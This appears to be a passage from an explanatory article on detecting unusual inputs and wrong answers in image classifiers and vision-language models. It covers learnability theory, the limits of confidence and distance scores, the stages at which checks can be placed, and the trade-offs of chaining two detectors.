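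Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, detection is not learnable under fairly mild conditions, and that for fully connected networks it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. (Digital images technically meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical use.) They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, but they also prove some positive results for images that clearly differ from the training set in both content and style.

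Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that the theory is less pessimistic if the number of examples required may vary from case to case, with no limit fixed in advance. Even then, it isn't enough that ordinary and unusual inputs don't overlap, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries. But detection becomes possible if every unusual input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every ordinary one. The detector can use a simple rule, which is to accept an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It then never accepts an unusual input, and it wrongly flags fewer ordinary ones as examples accumulate.

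Finding a distance that works this way is difficult. Two chest X-rays can look similar yet differ in nearly every pixel, and Smith and Gal note that pixel distance is a poor measure of visual similarity. Distances between features are usually better, but the network that confused dogs with cats shows that an unfamiliar input can have nearly the same features as a familiar one.

### The wrong question

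Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem, because the usual scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different population. Softmax confidence reflects how strongly a classifier favors one label over the others, and feature distance reflects how atypical the input's features are.

One way to detect unusual inputs is to give the classifier an extra label for "everything else". A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for that label, correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It did badly with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another way is to train the classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unusual images. This improved the detection of most new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered form. Detection improved slowly as models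 got larger. Even using the largest model's features, a classifier trained on examples of both ordinary and unusual images couldn't completely separate the two.

The objection also applies to measuring disagreement. As the amount of ordinary training data increases, the runs agree more closely on all inputs, including unusual ones. When the researchers increased the training data for a simple classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, this kind of detection got worse.

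Even a perfect estimate of $P(x)$, the probability of the input, may not be the best detector of unusual inputs, because detection also depends on where those inputs lie. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unusual inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, so it rates them as equally unusual, and its AUROC is 0.86. Flagging the larger numbers gives 0.92, although that rule is useless as a description of ordinary inputs.

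The objection is strong against claims to detect unknown inputs in general, but weaker against more modest uses. If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, it may be right to flag an ambiguous ordinary X-ray, even though that would count as an error in a test of out-of-distribution detection. An unfamiliar X-ray that the model reads correctly doesn't need a flag, and Li and colleagues themselves say that coping with such changes is often better than detecting them.

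Developers can also sometimes predict which unusual inputs will arrive. A hospital knows that its chest X-ray classifier may receive X-rays of hands and knees, so it can collect examples of these for an extra label. Li and colleagues accept that this can work when the examples are representative, but they consider it unrealistic to collect representative examples for a self-driving car, which may encounter something different every time.

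### Before, during and after the answer

Checks can take place at different stages, and they differ in what they require and what they miss.

| Stage | Check | What it requires | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Confirm that a file arrived and isn't blank | Ordinary software | The wrong patient's X-ray |
| Before | Probe the activations once the model has read the question | Access to the model, labelled examples | Kinds of question that the examples didn't cover |
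| During | Token probabilities, or conflict and ignorance | Access to the model's outputs or internals | Fluent answers to false premises, in the case of token probabilities |
| After | Compare several answers | Several times the computation | Errors that the model repeats |
| After | Compare the answer with documents or a web search | A reliable source | Claims that the source doesn't cover |

Checking the input before the model answers suits cases such as a missing picture or a false premise, where the problem is in the input. It also saves the computation of writing an answer when the input fails the check. Training on blank and wrong images, and asking separately whether a design is feasible, also help catch problems with the input.

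Checks during the answer add little computing time. Huang and colleagues computed conflict in less than a thousandth of a second per question, while the answer itself took about a tenth of a second. But developers who use a closed model through its maker's servers can't see the features, so they can't use this method.

Checks made after a model answers are mostly suited to detecting wrong answers. In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) trained many small classifiers on the activations that vision-language models produced while answering, then combined the best ones. The combined classifiers had AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.87 across three models and two question sets. Miyazato and colleagues counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so the result shows that activations can help detect wrong answers, but not that the classifiers would recognise a question without an answer.

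Instead of abstaining immediately after an alarm, a system could run a check that uses more compute or pass the input to a person. Wagner's probe only decided which questions got a more careful prompt. Suppose the 575 alarms in the earlier example go to a second check that also catches 80% of unusual inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second check confirms about 64 of the 80 correct alarms and 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 72% of the remaining alarms are correct.

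However, the system now lets through 36 of the 100 unusual inputs instead of 20. The two checks' errors also may not be independent. If both checks rely on the same model's confidence, an ambiguous but ordinary X-ray may trigger both, and both may miss a confident answer to a false premise.
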